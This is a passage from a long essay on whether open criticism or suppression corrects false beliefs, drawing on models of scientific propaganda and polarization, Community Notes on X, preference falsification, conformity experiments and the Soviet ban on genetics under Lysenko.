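The strength of the effect can be estimated roughly by counting each success as a point for B and each failure as a point against it. In this model, a policy maker who reasons by Bayes' rule needs to know only the total. A study of ten patients scores one point for B on average, but about five out of 20 such studies will wrongly count against B, by about 16 points in total. The propagandist passes on all five. To cancel them out, the policy maker would have to hear directly from about 16 of the 20 scientists. If she noticed when the propagandist was repeating a study she already knew about, nine would be enough.

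More research does not necessarily help. If the scientific community grows but policy makers still listen to the same number of scientists, a propagandist has more misleading studies to choose from.

Well-meaning journalists can do some of the same damage. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a journalist who reports one study for B and one against it in every round. The public still learned the truth, because the studies that favour B are on average a little stronger. But it learned more slowly than from two studies chosen at random, and with the numbers used above, only about a quarter as fast. This is a problem for the idea, shared by Mill and by Goldman and Cox, that true beliefs spread when every side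 has an advocate, because an audience that hears both sides equally may conclude that the evidence is equally divided.

A censor who looks for false statements will not stop a propagandist who cites only real studies. In *COVID-19 Misinformation and Disinformation on Social Networks*, Buzzell (2020) pointed out a similar gap in how Facebook and Twitter moderated posts early in the pandemic. They concentrated on posts that were false and harmful, so they tended to miss material that misled people without being false.

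A viewpoint ban would also distort the evidence, as the propagandist does. Suppose B is the better treatment, but a journal's editors refuse to publish any study that favours it. Of 20 studies with ten patients each, readers would see about five that count against B and about five ties, but none of the ten that support it. If B were worse than A, the same ban would hide only misleading studies, and readers would learn the truth faster. The ban therefore helps only if the editors already know which treatment is better. Weatherall and colleagues suggest remedies that work whichever treatment is better. Funders could pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones. Scientists could combine their small studies before publishing, or get more credit for strong studies that find nothing.

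### When people stop listening

The models so far assume that everybody accepts other people's evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, dropped this assumption because of a dispute about Lyme disease. Doctors disagree about whether the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Both camps want to help patients and can read the same research, but one camp regards its opponents as quacks, and the other suspects its opponents of serving industry.

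In their version of the treatment model, everyone sees everyone's results but trusts a colleague less if her credence is further from their own. Suppose Ian reports a result to Jill. The probability she gives to its being genuine is

trust = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − p)

Here d is the difference between their credences, p is how likely Jill thought such a result was before Ian reported it, and m is how quickly distrust grows with disagreement. Her new credence is a weighted average:

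trust × (her credence if the result is genuine) + (1 − trust) × (her credence if it is not)

Once m × d reaches 1, trust equals p, and Ian's report has no effect on her.

For example, let Ian's credence in B be 0.60 and Jill's 0.30, with m = 2. Ian tries B on ten patients and it works for seven. His credence rises to 0.88. If Jill trusted him fully, her credence would rise to 0.68, but because they disagree, it rises only to 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, yet the gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so Jill will trust Ian's next result even less. If she had started at 0.05, she would have ignored him from the beginning.

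In O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, communities without distrust always reached agreement, usually on the better treatment. With distrust, 40 per cent of runs ended in agreement on the better treatment, 10 per cent in agreement on the worse one, and 50 per cent in permanent division. They warn that the exact percentages depend on the settings they chose. When m, which sets how quickly distrust grows with disagreement, was 1, permanent division was impossible, but agreement took two or three times as long. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) also found that discounting other people's evidence delays the discovery of the truth.

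In this model, silencing the people who are wrong would achieve nothing. They use treatment A, so they produce no evidence about B that could mislead others, and they stay wrong because they ignore the evidence they receive. Silencing the people who are right would do great damage, because they use B and so produce all the evidence about it. A ban could also make things worse if it increased distrust, since a rise in the distrust parameter m from 1 to 2 can turn slow agreement into a permanent split.

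Distrust is sometimes useful, since a community does better if its members can learn to ignore someone like the tobacco propagandist. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that people should become wary of a source if its results keep differing from most others, not merely because they disagree with its conclusions. This approach is safer, but it can go wrong if most sources share a mistake. A hospital in Wuhan that counted patients with no link to the market would have reported figures that were unusual but more accurate than everyone else's.

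### Reasoning in groups

Unlike the simulated doctors, people in experiments can explain their reasons to one another. A well-known puzzle uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people have to say which ones they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

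Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave a puzzle of this kind to 143 undergraduates. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9 per cent solved it, compared with 75 per cent of the 20 groups of five or six. If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle alone, only about two in five groups would include such a person, so discussion must have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone. The size of this gain is uncertain because the study had so few participants.

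The puzzle suits open discussion unusually well because it has one right answer, and anyone who doubts it can imagine turning over the 7 and finding an E. None of the students had a political or professional reason to prefer a wrong answer. The result shows how effective criticism can be when people can recognise a good argument, but it is much weaker evidence about disputes where they can't check the answer or don't want to accept it.

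Some organisations that worry about too much agreement appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority whatever she thinks. If this worked as well as real disagreement, a community could exclude its dissenters and ask loyal members to present their objections. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared the two in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*. Groups with a member who sincerely disagreed produced more and better solutions to a problem than groups with a devil's advocate, and this held for three versions of the role.

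This result supports Mill's view that people need to hear an objection from someone who believes it. A sincere dissenter risks her colleagues' disapproval, which may make them wonder what she has noticed, while someone playing devil's advocate gives them no such reason to reconsider. However, the experiment measured the solutions people thought of, not whether they ended up with true beliefs. The sincere dissenters made other people think harder, but sincere dissenters can still be wrong.

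### False news and added corrections

People on social media rarely discuss a claim at length before passing it on. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Fact-checkers had judged each story true or false. People were 70 per cent more likely to retweet the false stories than the true ones, which took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people.

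These counts measure sharing, not belief, and cover only stories that somebody thought worth checking. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later analysis of the same data found similar patterns of spread for true and false stories that reached the same number of people. False stories seem to have taken no special route through the network, but people passed them on more readily.

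Corrections also start at a disadvantage. Zollman's 2025 review describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which people take up and share a correction only if they have already heard the error. Fewer people can therefore spread the correction than could spread the error.

X, formerly Twitter, uses a system called Community Notes to try to speed up corrections. Volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. The post stays up, so the system tests the effect of adding criticism rather than removing posts.

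Slaughter and colleagues followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. To estimate what would have happened without a note, they compared each of these posts with a weighted average of posts that never received a note but had attracted similar attention before the note appeared.

| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
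|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The columns differ so much because the notes arrive late. The figures imply that about three quarters of a typical post's reposts came before the note appeared. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites similar findings that notes became visible after roughly 80 per cent of a post's engagement had occurred. Estimates of how well notes work vary. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions a team that first found notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61 per cent on average, and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

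In the first section's model, late correction alone can leave a community unable to correct its errors. Suppose an error spreads at a rate of 0.10, and criticism has a strength of 0.25 when everyone who sees the error also sees the correction. If the correction comes so late that only a quarter of the audience sees it, the strength of criticism falls to about 0.06 and the tipping point falls to zero, so every error grows. Even the rarest errors shrink only if more than 40 per cent of the audience sees the correction.

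*Needs More Ratings* cites a finding that X never displays a note on 91 per cent of the posts for which somebody has proposed one. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that even on posts users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to explain or check, X displayed only 18.8 per cent of the 8,018 notes volunteers had written. Displayed notes can also disappear as more ratings come in. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2 per cent of them did, and more often on posts about health and politics.

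Some of the missing notes were probably wrong or unnecessary. Medical professionals judged 98 per cent of the published notes about covid-19 vaccines to be accurate, so the notes that do appear seem to be good on at least some subjects. X's rule protects accuracy by requiring agreement between opponents, but it works worst on subjects that divide them. The volunteers also rely on experts. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that about a third of notes cite a fact-checking source.

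The system can correct people who believe a false post, but it doesn't help when they wrongly doubt an accurate one. Volunteers can write a note saying that a post is accurate, but *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that such notes can't receive the "Helpful" status required for display. X stopped rating these notes in March 2022 because people often said the post didn't need one. It has since resumed rating them but still doesn't display them. This makes sense for ordinary posts, but not when most people wrongly believe that a post is false, because they then need a note defending it.

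Corrections do not seem to make the people who receive them post less misleading content. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a fact-checking note appeared on one of their posts, and compared them with accounts whose posts had notes proposed but never shown. On average, the corrected accounts posted as much as before, and no less of it was misleading. The quarter of accounts that an AI model had rated most misleading before the correction posted 10.2 per cent more after it, and there was weaker evidence that their misleading posts rose by 8.3 per cent.

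Mill expected criticism to harden partisans and to persuade calmer listeners. The evidence from X fits this fairly well. Readers share a post much less once they see a note on it, while its author keeps posting as before. But we can't tell from the authors' later posts whether they privately changed their minds, and readers who decline to share a claim may still believe it.

### When criticism is strong

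Open discussion corrects errors best when people can check the answer, objectors mean what they say, and the audience can follow their arguments. The card puzzle had a checkable answer that listeners could understand. The policy makers in the tobacco model failed because they could not see how the propagandist had selected her evidence, and Jill failed because she had stopped listening to anyone who disagreed with her. A sound correction also does little good after most of the audience has left.

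In the first section's model, suppression can help where criticism is weak, if it silences more of the error than of the correction. But criticism is often weak because the question is hard to check, and moderators have trouble checking it too. They are better placed when they know the answer and the audience doesn't, as with a fake cancer cure, or when a sound correction would arrive too late. When experts disagree, the difficulty that makes open discussion unreliable also makes moderators more likely to silence the wrong side.

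## What people conceal when speaking is costly

Punishing a critic stops her from talking but doesn't make her forget what she knows. If enough people still privately know a suppressed truth, their community could recover it quickly once speaking becomes safer. Whether it does depends on what persuades people to speak and how long their private knowledge lasts.

### Deciding when to speak

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) used preference falsification, or misrepresenting one's real preferences in public, to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. In his theory, people choose a public position by considering both their reputation and their integrity. Reputation matters because each side rewards its supporters, and a side with more supporters can reward them better. People also value integrity, so they dislike saying what they don't believe. They ignore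 their own effect on the outcome, since one voice among millions hardly matters.

A simplified version of his model shows how these combine. Let x be how strongly someone privately rejects an orthodoxy, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of people who openly reject it. Suppose the reward for joining either side equals that side's share of public support. She will speak against the orthodoxy if

S + x > (1 − S) + (1 − x)

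The left side is the total reputation and integrity she gets from dissenting, and the right side is the total she gets from conforming. The condition simplifies to S > 1 − x, so someone whose x is 0.8 will speak when more than 20 per cent of people already have.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this kind of number a threshold. A person's threshold is how many others must act before she will. Imagine ten people who all privately reject an orthodoxy but differ in how many others they need to hear first:

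| Group | Thresholds of the ten people | How many end up speaking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| Second | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Third | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In the first group, nobody is willing to speak first, so everyone stays silent. The second group differs by one person, who will speak even if nobody else has. After she speaks, the person with a threshold of 1 speaks too, then the person who needs two others to have spoken, and so on until all ten have spoken. In the third group, she speaks but nobody is willing to speak second.

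An anonymous survey would find ten dissenters in every group. A visitor who only listened would think that the first group was content, the second was full of dissent and the third had a single dissenter. Granovetter made the same point with a crowd of 100 people, in which changing one person's threshold reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one. He warned that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does.

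The first section's model assumed that everyone who rejects a false belief argues against it. When people have thresholds for speaking, criticism can disappear even if nobody holds the belief, and a small change may bring it back. If a false rumour convinced the first group that somebody had already spoken, the two people with thresholds of 1 would speak and the rest would follow. The same would happen if the authorities relaxed penalties enough to lower everyone's threshold by one.

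Persuading people in private may do little to change what they say in public. In Kuran's model, a community can become far more hostile to an orthodoxy without anyone saying so, because people who have changed their minds still won't be the first to speak. A critic who circulates good evidence and sees no reaction can't tell whether she has failed or has convinced nearly everybody.

Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* describes experiments in which committed activists tried to change a convention that the rest of their group had adopted. They succeeded once they made up about a quarter of the group. With 22 or 23 per cent they seemed to be making no progress, and in one case adding one activist turned complete failure into success. The participants had no reason to fear punishment and were choosing an arbitrary convention, so the 25 per cent figure may not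 apply to orthodoxies. But the experiments suggest that dissenters can be close to succeeding without knowing it.

### Decades of silence and weeks of collapse

East Germany gives some support to both predictions about suppression. In June 1953 half a million people revolted, and the regime put down the revolt by force. According to *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997), the country then had no mass demonstrations for 36 years. On 25 September 1989 people in Leipzig began to march every Monday. More than 300,000 marched on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell three days later, and within another year the country had ceased to exist.

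In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied his theory to these events and argued that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments so well that they misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed. The Soviet leadership did not expect the collapse either. On the day the Wall fell, it did not discuss Germany because it was worrying about the Baltic states, according to archives described in *The New York Review of Books*.

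Kuran had published the theory a few months before these revolutions, using older examples. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led Iran's revolution, privately told associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men his age would not live to see Russia's great explosion, and the Tsar fell within weeks.

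These regimes lasted a long time and then fell quickly, so they can be cited as evidence either that errors become entrenched or that errors correct themselves. The East Germans had probably not been hiding the same views for 36 years. Opinion surveys that the East European Communist parties kept secret found much more doubt than people admitted in public, but also a good deal of sincere faith in socialist institutions. That faith fell sharply only after 1985. So the silence in 1989 mostly concealed a recent change of mind, and for much of the time before that, many people had believed at least part of what they were saying.

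Events abroad also made it easier to speak. The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* recounts that mass marches in Hungary that spring led to negotiations with the government, and that the opposition won an election in Poland that summer. Students in Prague began their own revolution about a week after the Wall fell. People might have waited much longer to speak if those in neighbouring countries had all stayed silent.

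Kuran's theory is hard to test, because hidden opposition and sincere support look the same from outside. Part of his evidence about Iran comes from people who said after the revolution that they had resented joining the Shah's political party four years earlier. But by his own account, people exaggerate their past opposition once the opposition has won. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's later book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, thought that its case studies made little use of the formal model and that numerical examples would have helped. Kuran has said that a theory that accurately predicted revolutions would refute him, but it would refute only his claim that they are unpredictable and would leave open how much people had been hiding.

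The sudden collapse of an orthodoxy is also poor evidence that the opinion replacing it is true. The example of the ten people would work the same way if the orthodoxy were true. People with high thresholds join when it becomes risky not to, even if they privately prefer the old view. Many Iranians who marched against the Shah had done well under him, and others did not want a theocracy. The new government made criticism of Islam a crime and imprisoned or executed thousands of people who had marched. Kuran thinks that revolutionary governments persecute their own supporters because they know that many of those supporters may be pretending.

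### One dissenter

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments in which the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would deny something they could plainly see. A group of students looked at a line and said which of three others was the same length. All but one of them were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds his helpers all gave the same wrong answer. People doing this task alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. Asch's 123 subjects gave the wrong answer in about 37 per cent of the rounds in which the others did, though about a quarter of the subjects never gave in.

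If one other person in the group gave the right answer, subjects went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. When the dissenter instead chose a line even further from the right length than the majority's choice, subjects still gave wrong answers only 9 per cent of the time. So a dissenter can make it easier for other people to tell the truth even if she is wrong herself, and a moderator who silences mistaken people may not notice that this help is lost. When the subject's ally joined the majority halfway through, the subject began conforming again.

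Most of the subjects who gave in were probably concealing what they saw. In a later version, Asch let the subject write his answers privately after hearing the others, and errors fell by about two thirds. Some errors remained, and some subjects told him afterwards that they had decided the majority must be right. Social pressure therefore changed some people's beliefs as well as their statements, even about the lengths of lines.

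These subjects were young American men who risked only a little embarrassment. They could also see the evidence for themselves, which people arguing about economics or the causes of a disease usually can't. When people can't check an answer, more of them will probably believe the majority.

### Enforcing a rule that hardly anyone accepts

Fear explains why people obey an orthodoxy they reject, but not why they punish others for breaking it. The sociologist Michael Macy compares these enforcers to the courtiers in Hans Christian Andersen's story who praise the emperor's invisible clothes. He argues that a population can fall into this trap without a dictator to start it.

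In *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), Centola, Willer and Macy built a computer model of how this might happen. A few fanatics support a norm and everyone else opposes it. Opponents comply if the pressure from the people around them outweighs their convictions. Enforcing the norm takes extra effort, so they enforce it only under greater pressure.

For example, suppose that ten people in a community of 1,000 are fanatics who enforce the norm, and the other 990 reject it. Those others comply when more than 10 per cent of the people they can see are enforcing the norm, and start enforcing it themselves at 20 per cent. If everyone can see everyone, only 1 per cent are enforcing it, so nobody else complies. But if the members live on a grid and each sees only eight neighbours, someone who lives next to two fanatics sees 25 per cent of her neighbours enforcing the norm, and she joins them. Her other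 neighbours then feel pressure from her as well. If just two of the fanatics live side by side, the norm will spread from them until the whole community is enforcing it.

Centola and colleagues found the same contrast in their simulations. Very unpopular norms could not take over when everyone was connected to everyone else, but they could start locally and spread when people saw only their neighbours. Adding ties between distant people made their spread less likely.

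Limited contact helped the doctors in Zollman's simulations because the evidence they shared was sometimes misleading. In the emperor's model, people pass on pressure rather than evidence, and a wider view lets them see how few fanatics there are. Separate forums may therefore keep one run of misleading evidence from convincing a whole community, but they may also make it easier for a few zealots to take over one forum.

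Before running their experiments, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy predicted in a research proposal, kept in the Grantome database, that people will enforce norms they privately doubt in order to look sincere. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009) reports the results. In two experiments, a wine tasting and an exercise in judging an academic text, participants faced pressure to agree with the rest of their group. Those who gave in then publicly criticised the one person who hadn't, but they were less critical when they could give their ratings privately. In a third study, observers took such criticism as a sign that the critic sincerely supported the norm.

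This makes suppression harder to interpret. In the earlier model, only believers silence critics, so there is less silencing when fewer people hold the false belief. But if people who don't hold it also punish dissenters to avoid suspicion, the silencing can continue after nearly everyone has stopped believing. Each person who punishes a dissenter also gives the others another reason to think the belief is popular. Participants in the experiments risked only the disapproval of strangers, and people who could lose their jobs might be much more eager to look sincere.

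### Telling people what others think

If people are silent partly because they misjudge one another, accurate information about what others believe might free them to act. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested this in *Misperceived Social Norms*. By custom, a Saudi husband had the final say over whether his wife took a job. The researchers brought together about 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. They asked each man anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and then how many others in the room he thought had said yes. Some 87 per cent said yes, but the average guess was 63 per cent.

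The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a gift card and a service that would help his wife look for work. Among those who had learned the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. When the researchers telephoned three to five months later, about 16 per cent of the men who had learned the figure said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. About 6 per cent said their wives had been to an interview, compared with about 1 per cent of the rest. Slightly more of their wives had found jobs, but that difference could be due to chance.

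This study is strong because the men gave up something to use the service and were chosen at random to hear the figure. Its evidence on what happened later is weaker, because it relies on what the husbands reported and the researchers could not reach some of them.

It also shows what can be done when nobody will speak first, since each man learned what the others thought without anyone identifying himself. But an anonymous poll helps dissenters only if there are many of them. If the researchers had found that 87 per cent of the men sincerely opposed women working, publishing the figure would probably have made the other 13 per cent more cautious. A poll would also do little against an orthodoxy enforced by the police, because people would still fear arrest after learning that their neighbours agreed with them.

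### Surveys of self-censorship

Many US surveys have asked people whether they hold back their opinions. *Keeping Your Mouth Shut* (Gibson and Sutherland, 2023) reports that 13 per cent of Americans said in 1954 that they did not feel free to speak their minds, compared with 40 per cent in 2019. The 1954 figure dates from Senator McCarthy's campaign against suspected communists, so this would be a remarkable change.

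But the question was whether people felt as free to speak "as you used to". Someone who had always been afraid could truthfully answer that nothing had changed, while someone who had once been outspoken might say she felt less free after becoming slightly more careful. People answered by comparing the present with their own past, and those surveyed in 1954 had a different past. The survey therefore can't show whether Americans were more silent in 2019.

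A 2020 poll by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that 62 per cent of Americans said they had political views they were afraid to share because others might find them offensive. Some may have been hiding useful objections, and others may just have been avoiding a quarrel.

In 2024 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a campaign group that Lukianoff heads, surveyed more than 6,000 academics at 55 American colleges and universities. Thirty-five per cent said they had recently toned down a piece of writing for fear of controversy, compared with 9 per cent in a survey from the 1950s. The earlier survey covered only social scientists, who worked in a much smaller university system. Academics who worry about free speech may have been more likely to answer the 2024 survey, although the most frightened may have ignored it.

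None of these figures shows whether the withheld opinions were true, or whether each side withheld its opinions equally. Clark and colleagues came closer to answering the second question in a 2024 paper, *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*. They asked professors about ten taboo conclusions. For every conclusion, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Professors who were more confident that the conclusions were true reported more self-censorship.

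Suppose that 40 of 100 professors think a conclusion is true and 60 think it is false. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second keep quiet, 20 will speak for it and 54 against. A newcomer who counts the voices on each side will think that 27 per cent of the field accepts the conclusion, rather than 40 per cent. This distortion occurs whether or not the conclusion is true, so it doesn't show that the field is protecting an error.

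### Hidden and lost knowledge

Most people in these studies knew what they thought and hid it. Learning one number was enough to change what the Saudi men did. But suppression also keeps some people from ever hearing the evidence, and they have no hidden opinion to reveal when it ends.

Kuran (1993), in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought*, argues that an idea people are afraid to express tends to become one that doesn't occur to them. People rely on what others say for many of their judgements, so if everyone publicly endorses a belief, some will come to hold it. The next generation then grows up without hearing any objections, and people seldom reconsider what their parents treated as settled. Scott Alexander's parable of the lightning describes the same danger for students whose teachers dare not warn them.

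Kuran expects this to happen faster with some beliefs than with others. He distinguishes hard beliefs, which people base on their own observation and reasoning, from soft beliefs, which they hold only because others do. An East German could see for himself that a shop was empty, but he had to rely on what others said about how a different economic system would have stocked it. Even many East European dissidents who openly attacked their governments remained socialists of some kind until the 1980s. A hidden hard belief can last as long as the person who holds it, and longer if others can still observe the facts behind it.

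A community that restricts discussion may have limited time to lift the restrictions. Suppose that 60 per cent of its members know the truth about something but all of them hide it, and that every ten years a fifth of the members are replaced by newcomers who believe what they hear in public. The share who know the truth will fall to 48 per cent after ten years and 38 per cent after twenty. With the first section's values for spread and criticism, open discussion can correct the false belief only if more than 40 per cent of people know the truth. The community will therefore recover if it lifts its restrictions after ten years, but not after twenty.

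If private conversation lets newcomers learn the truth half as often as existing members know it, the share who know the truth takes forty years to fall below 40 per cent. If newcomers learn it as often as existing members know it, that share does not fall, however long the silence lasts. Private teaching, hidden records and specialists who carry on working, as some Soviet geneticists did, can therefore matter a great deal even if they don't change what people say in public.

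These invented figures leave out rediscovery. If anyone can check the truth, newcomers will keep rediscovering it. If checking it requires a laboratory, a trained team or documents that somebody has destroyed, ending the suppression will leave people free to speak, but none of them will know the truth.

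## Errors enforced by the state: Soviet genetics and China's grain reports

In 1948 the Soviet Union outlawed genetics, and the subject did not fully return to its schools and laboratories until after 1964. Ten years after the ban, Chinese officials began to report imaginary harvests, and the government relied on those reports to take so much grain that millions of people starved. Many people in each country knew the truth all along but could not safely say it, because both states punished people who pointed out the mistake. Both states eventually abandoned their mistakes.

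### Lysenko's promises

Soviet genetics was among the best in the world in the 1920s. Its leading figure, the botanist Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about 50 countries and, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, ran 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers. Then Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms, food ran short, and the government wanted quick remedies.

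*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, proposed chilling the seeds of winter cereals and sowing them in spring, a technique known as vernalisation. Vernalisation can make plants ripen sooner, but earlier researchers in Russia, Germany and the United States had not found that it raised yields. Lysenko also believed that the chilled plants passed the change on to their offspring, which geneticists already knew to be false.

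In 1929 several leading plant scientists called the technique promising and advised thorough tests before farms adopted it. The government ordered farms to adopt it anyway in 1931. By 1935 it had proved very laborious, and sometimes harmful because fewer seeds germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

Bad harvests increased the Soviet government's support for Lysenko, even though he had promised good ones, because hunger made officials keener on anyone who offered a fast cure. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce a new variety, and Lysenko said he needed two or three. After the famine of 1932–33, in which about 6 million people died, the agriculture minister told Vavilov to give Lysenko his full support. Lysenko did not cause that famine or the one that killed about 2 million people after the Second World War. After the second famine,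 he promised Stalin a wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms a hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 or 800.

Meanwhile, the state was killing people who might have brought up the earlier promises. It shot 12 of the 52 members of the Soviet agricultural academy between 1936 and 1938, and Lysenko became the academy's president in 1938. The following year, he and his ally Isai Prezent complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was trying to give "the impression of science being persecuted in our country". The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

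### Data that fitted Mendel

Geneticists and their allies could still publish at this stage. In 1939 N. I. Ermolaeva repeated some of Gregor Mendel's pea experiments. Under Mendel's law, when hybrid plants pollinate themselves, three quarters of their offspring, on average, have the dominant form of a trait, such as yellow seed leaves instead of green ones. Ermolaeva found that the proportion varied a lot from one family of plants to another, and she concluded that the law was false.

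The geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovsky showed her article to Kolmogorov, the mathematician whose usual prudence Aaronson recommends. Kolmogorov replied in 1940 that chance alone should produce this much variation. If m of a family's n plants have the dominant form, its distance from Mendel's ratio is

Δ = (m/n − 3/4) / √(3/(16n))

In large families, Δ should fall above 1 or below −1 by chance about 32 per cent of the time. Kolmogorov counted 32 such families out of 98 for one trait (33 per cent) and 38 out of 123 for another (31 per cent). Ermolaeva had treated these families as a refutation of Mendel's law, but there were almost exactly as many of them as the law predicts. In a family of 20 plants, for example, the law predicts an average of 15 with the dominant form, but about 44 per cent of such families will differ from that number by two or more.

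Kolmogorov called Ermolaeva's data "a new brilliant confirmation of Mendel's laws". Stark and Seneta, in *A.N. Kolmogorov's defence of Mendelism*, rechecked his work and found that he was right about Mendel but overstated the evidence. His formal test was meant for continuous measurements and large families, but half the families for one trait had fewer than 12 plants. He also didn't look for mistakes in the experiment, such as a supposed hybrid whose 17 offspring all had the recessive form. Stark and Seneta repeated the analysis using only families of at least 20 plants. They found that, if Mendel's law is true, chance would produce departures at least as large as Ermolaeva's about 9 per cent of the time for one trait and 11 per cent for the other, so her data are compatible with the law.

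Lysenko and the Marxist philosopher Ernst Kolman answered Kolmogorov in the same journal. Kolman argued that data compatible with Mendel's theory might also fit other theories. This is true, but Ermolaeva had claimed that her data disproved Mendel, so to answer her Kolmogorov only needed to show that the data were compatible with Mendel's law.

The exchange met Longino's first condition, because there was a recognised place to publish criticism, but not her second, because Lysenko's side ignored the criticism. The police arrested Vavilov the same year.

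Defending genetics later became dangerous for statisticians. Vasilii Nemchinov, who ran Moscow's main agricultural college, said in 1948 that he could verify the chromosome theory of inheritance statistically, and he lost his post. The mathematician Sergei Bernstein refused to cut a few pages on Mendel from his probability textbook, so the new edition never went to press. In 1950 another leading mathematician, Boris Gnedenko, publicly regretted his colleagues' support for Mendel because he saw that probability theory was coming under attack. The authorities had begun to restrict the mathematics that people could use to check a false belief about inheritance in peas. Zack Davis's joke about a calculator that could not show 13 was about this kind of restriction.

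### The August session

For about three years after the war, open criticism of Lysenko seemed to be working. Biologists and plant breeders sent the Communist Party many complaints, and leaders of the Academy of Sciences protested against his election to its governing body. In November 1947 and February 1948, specialists from several fields attacked his ideas at conferences in Moscow.

Lysenko had already asked Stalin for protection. In a letter of October 1947, he wrote that Western countries did not use genetics to improve farming and that genetics served "reactionary purposes of eugenics, racism". This appeal to consequences had no bearing on whether genetics was correct. Stalin replied four days later that Lysenko's school was the only scientific one.

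The agricultural academy met from 31 July to 7 August 1948, in front of about 700 people. Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's opening speech himself. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing statement Lysenko revealed that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, which meant nobody could safely disagree with it. Three of the eight recanted at once and four later. The eighth, Joseph Rapoport, refused. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

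At the meeting, 86 per cent of the speeches supported Lysenko, but this overstated how many experts agreed with him, because some speakers were practising preference falsification, which means professing views they did not hold. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding, disease-resistant wheat, but he told the meeting that he owed it to Lysenko's school. As Borinskaya and colleagues point out, his talk showed that leading breeders were still working as Vavilov had taught them.

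After the meeting, the government took control of who could teach and what students could read. It dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or rank. Prezent took charge of biology at Moscow State University and of a department in Leningrad. Officials destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains geneticists used in experiments. In 1950, a student who doubted Lysenko would have struggled to find a teacher, book or specimen that could settle those doubts.

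Other bad ideas then flourished. In 1950 official meetings condemned major achievements in physiology, cell biology and microbiology. They praised Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have watched cells form from shapeless living matter, and Gevork Bosh'ian, who claimed that viruses turned into bacteria. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that people who are forbidden to criticise one idea soon accept others like it.

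The reaction abroad suggests how much the ban prolonged the error. Prominent British geneticists criticised Lysenko's views within months. In Japan, where nobody banned genetics but few scientists knew much about its recent advances, specialists discussed his ideas seriously until the mid-1950s. Hungarian scientists began to criticise them in 1953, Polish newspapers stopped promoting them after 1956, and in Romania they lasted until the mid-1960s. East German biologists mostly ignored Lysenko's ideas, although their government was a Soviet ally. A country with free discussion could still take years to reject Lysenko if it had few experts, but the Soviet Union took longer than Japan despite having plenty of them.

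### How Lysenko lost power

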